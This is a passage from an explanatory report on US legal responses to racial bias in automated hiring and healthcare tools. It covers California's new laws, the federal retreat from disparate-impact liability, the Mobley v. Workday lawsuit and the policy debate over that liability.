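These laws mainly determine who may audit, and they don't require an employer to commission a racial bias audit. They cover audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so the register's value will depend on which other laws call for audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia.

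Two other new laws are narrower. One bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the other requires companies that build software to support doctors' decisions to make a reasonable effort against bias they know about or could predict. A developer that has never compared results by race may know of little bias, but if similar tools have shown bias, it will find it harder to argue that its own was unpredictable.

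### The federal turn against disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It told agencies to give such cases low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing the regulations that apply the doctrine to organisations with federal funding. Several agencies followed:

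- The EEOC decided to close its pending investigations based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. It has since planned to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.
- The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in December 2025. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, such as police forces, schools and many hospitals.
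- The CFPB began removing the doctrine from its lending rules in November 2025, and the housing department began doing the same for its rules in January 2026.
- The Office of Legal Counsel argued in 2026 that federal regulators had applied the doctrine unconstitutionally.

The effect differs between areas of law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still file a charge with the EEOC, obtain a notice of their right to sue and go to court themselves. The Supreme Court also recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But the Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. If a federal agency repeals those regulations or stops enforcing them, private individuals cannot bring the claims in its place.

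States can also continue to enforce their own laws, including those of Illinois and California. The administration has challenged this too, with a separate executive order targeting state AI laws. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the order complicates matters for companies in Colorado. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates worry federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but lawsuits and threats to funding can make a state less willing to enforce one.

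### Mobley v. Workday

A private lawsuit in California shows what can happen without federal enforcement. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every application failed. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given its software the job of rejecting candidates. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. A year before the executive order, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's position on Workday's liability.

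In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. That order did not cover race. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

The case matters for racial bias because of the agency theory, under which a software provider can be liable. An applicant rejected by 100 employers would struggle to sue each one, but the provider has records from all of them. If courts accept this theory, the provider has a reason to monitor its software across customers, and plaintiffs can ask the court to order it to hand over data that an outside auditor would not see.

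### The dispute over liability

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it pushes employers towards the racial discrimination the law is meant to prevent. An employer that fears a lawsuit can bring selection rates closer together by favouring applicants from the group with the lower rate. In the worked example with 400 Black applicants, 12 more recommendations would have removed the four-fifths flag, whether or not those 12 people were suited to the job. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that the doctrine would eventually have to be reconciled with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

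Critics also object that an employer may have to answer for gaps between groups that it did not create. If schools in a city have served one group badly, an accurate test of job skills will probably show a disparity. Proving that the test is necessary costs money, so a small firm may drop the test and rely on interviews, where bias is harder to detect.

Supporters reply that an employer can still defend a practice that the job requires, so it need not balance its workforce by race. Dropping Duke Power's diploma rule, for example, required no racial quota and removed a barrier for both Black and White applicants without a diploma.

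AI strengthens the case for the disparate impact doctrine in one respect. Disparate treatment is hard to prove when a model has no race field and its makers did not want to discriminate. For example, the healthcare algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need disadvantaged sick Black patients without anyone having to intend it. A rule limited to intentional discrimination would give the algorithm's owner little legal reason to fix it.

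The objection about racial balancing is serious when the remedy is a separate cut-off for each race, but much weaker when the remedy is a better outcome label or the removal of an unnecessary requirement, because everyone then faces the same rule. This favours keeping the liability but giving the justification for the system more weight than the ratio of selection rates. Failing the four-fifths rule should start an investigation, and a court should ask whether the system predicts good work and whether a fairer one would predict it equally well.

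Liability gives companies a reason to find and fix disparities, but Local Law 144 exposed the risk that a written audit could become evidence against the company that commissioned it. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour to employers that publish audits under a local law. A limited safe harbour could protect an employer from extra penalties based on its own audit if the employer published the results and fixed the fault promptly. Rejected applicants could still seek compensation.
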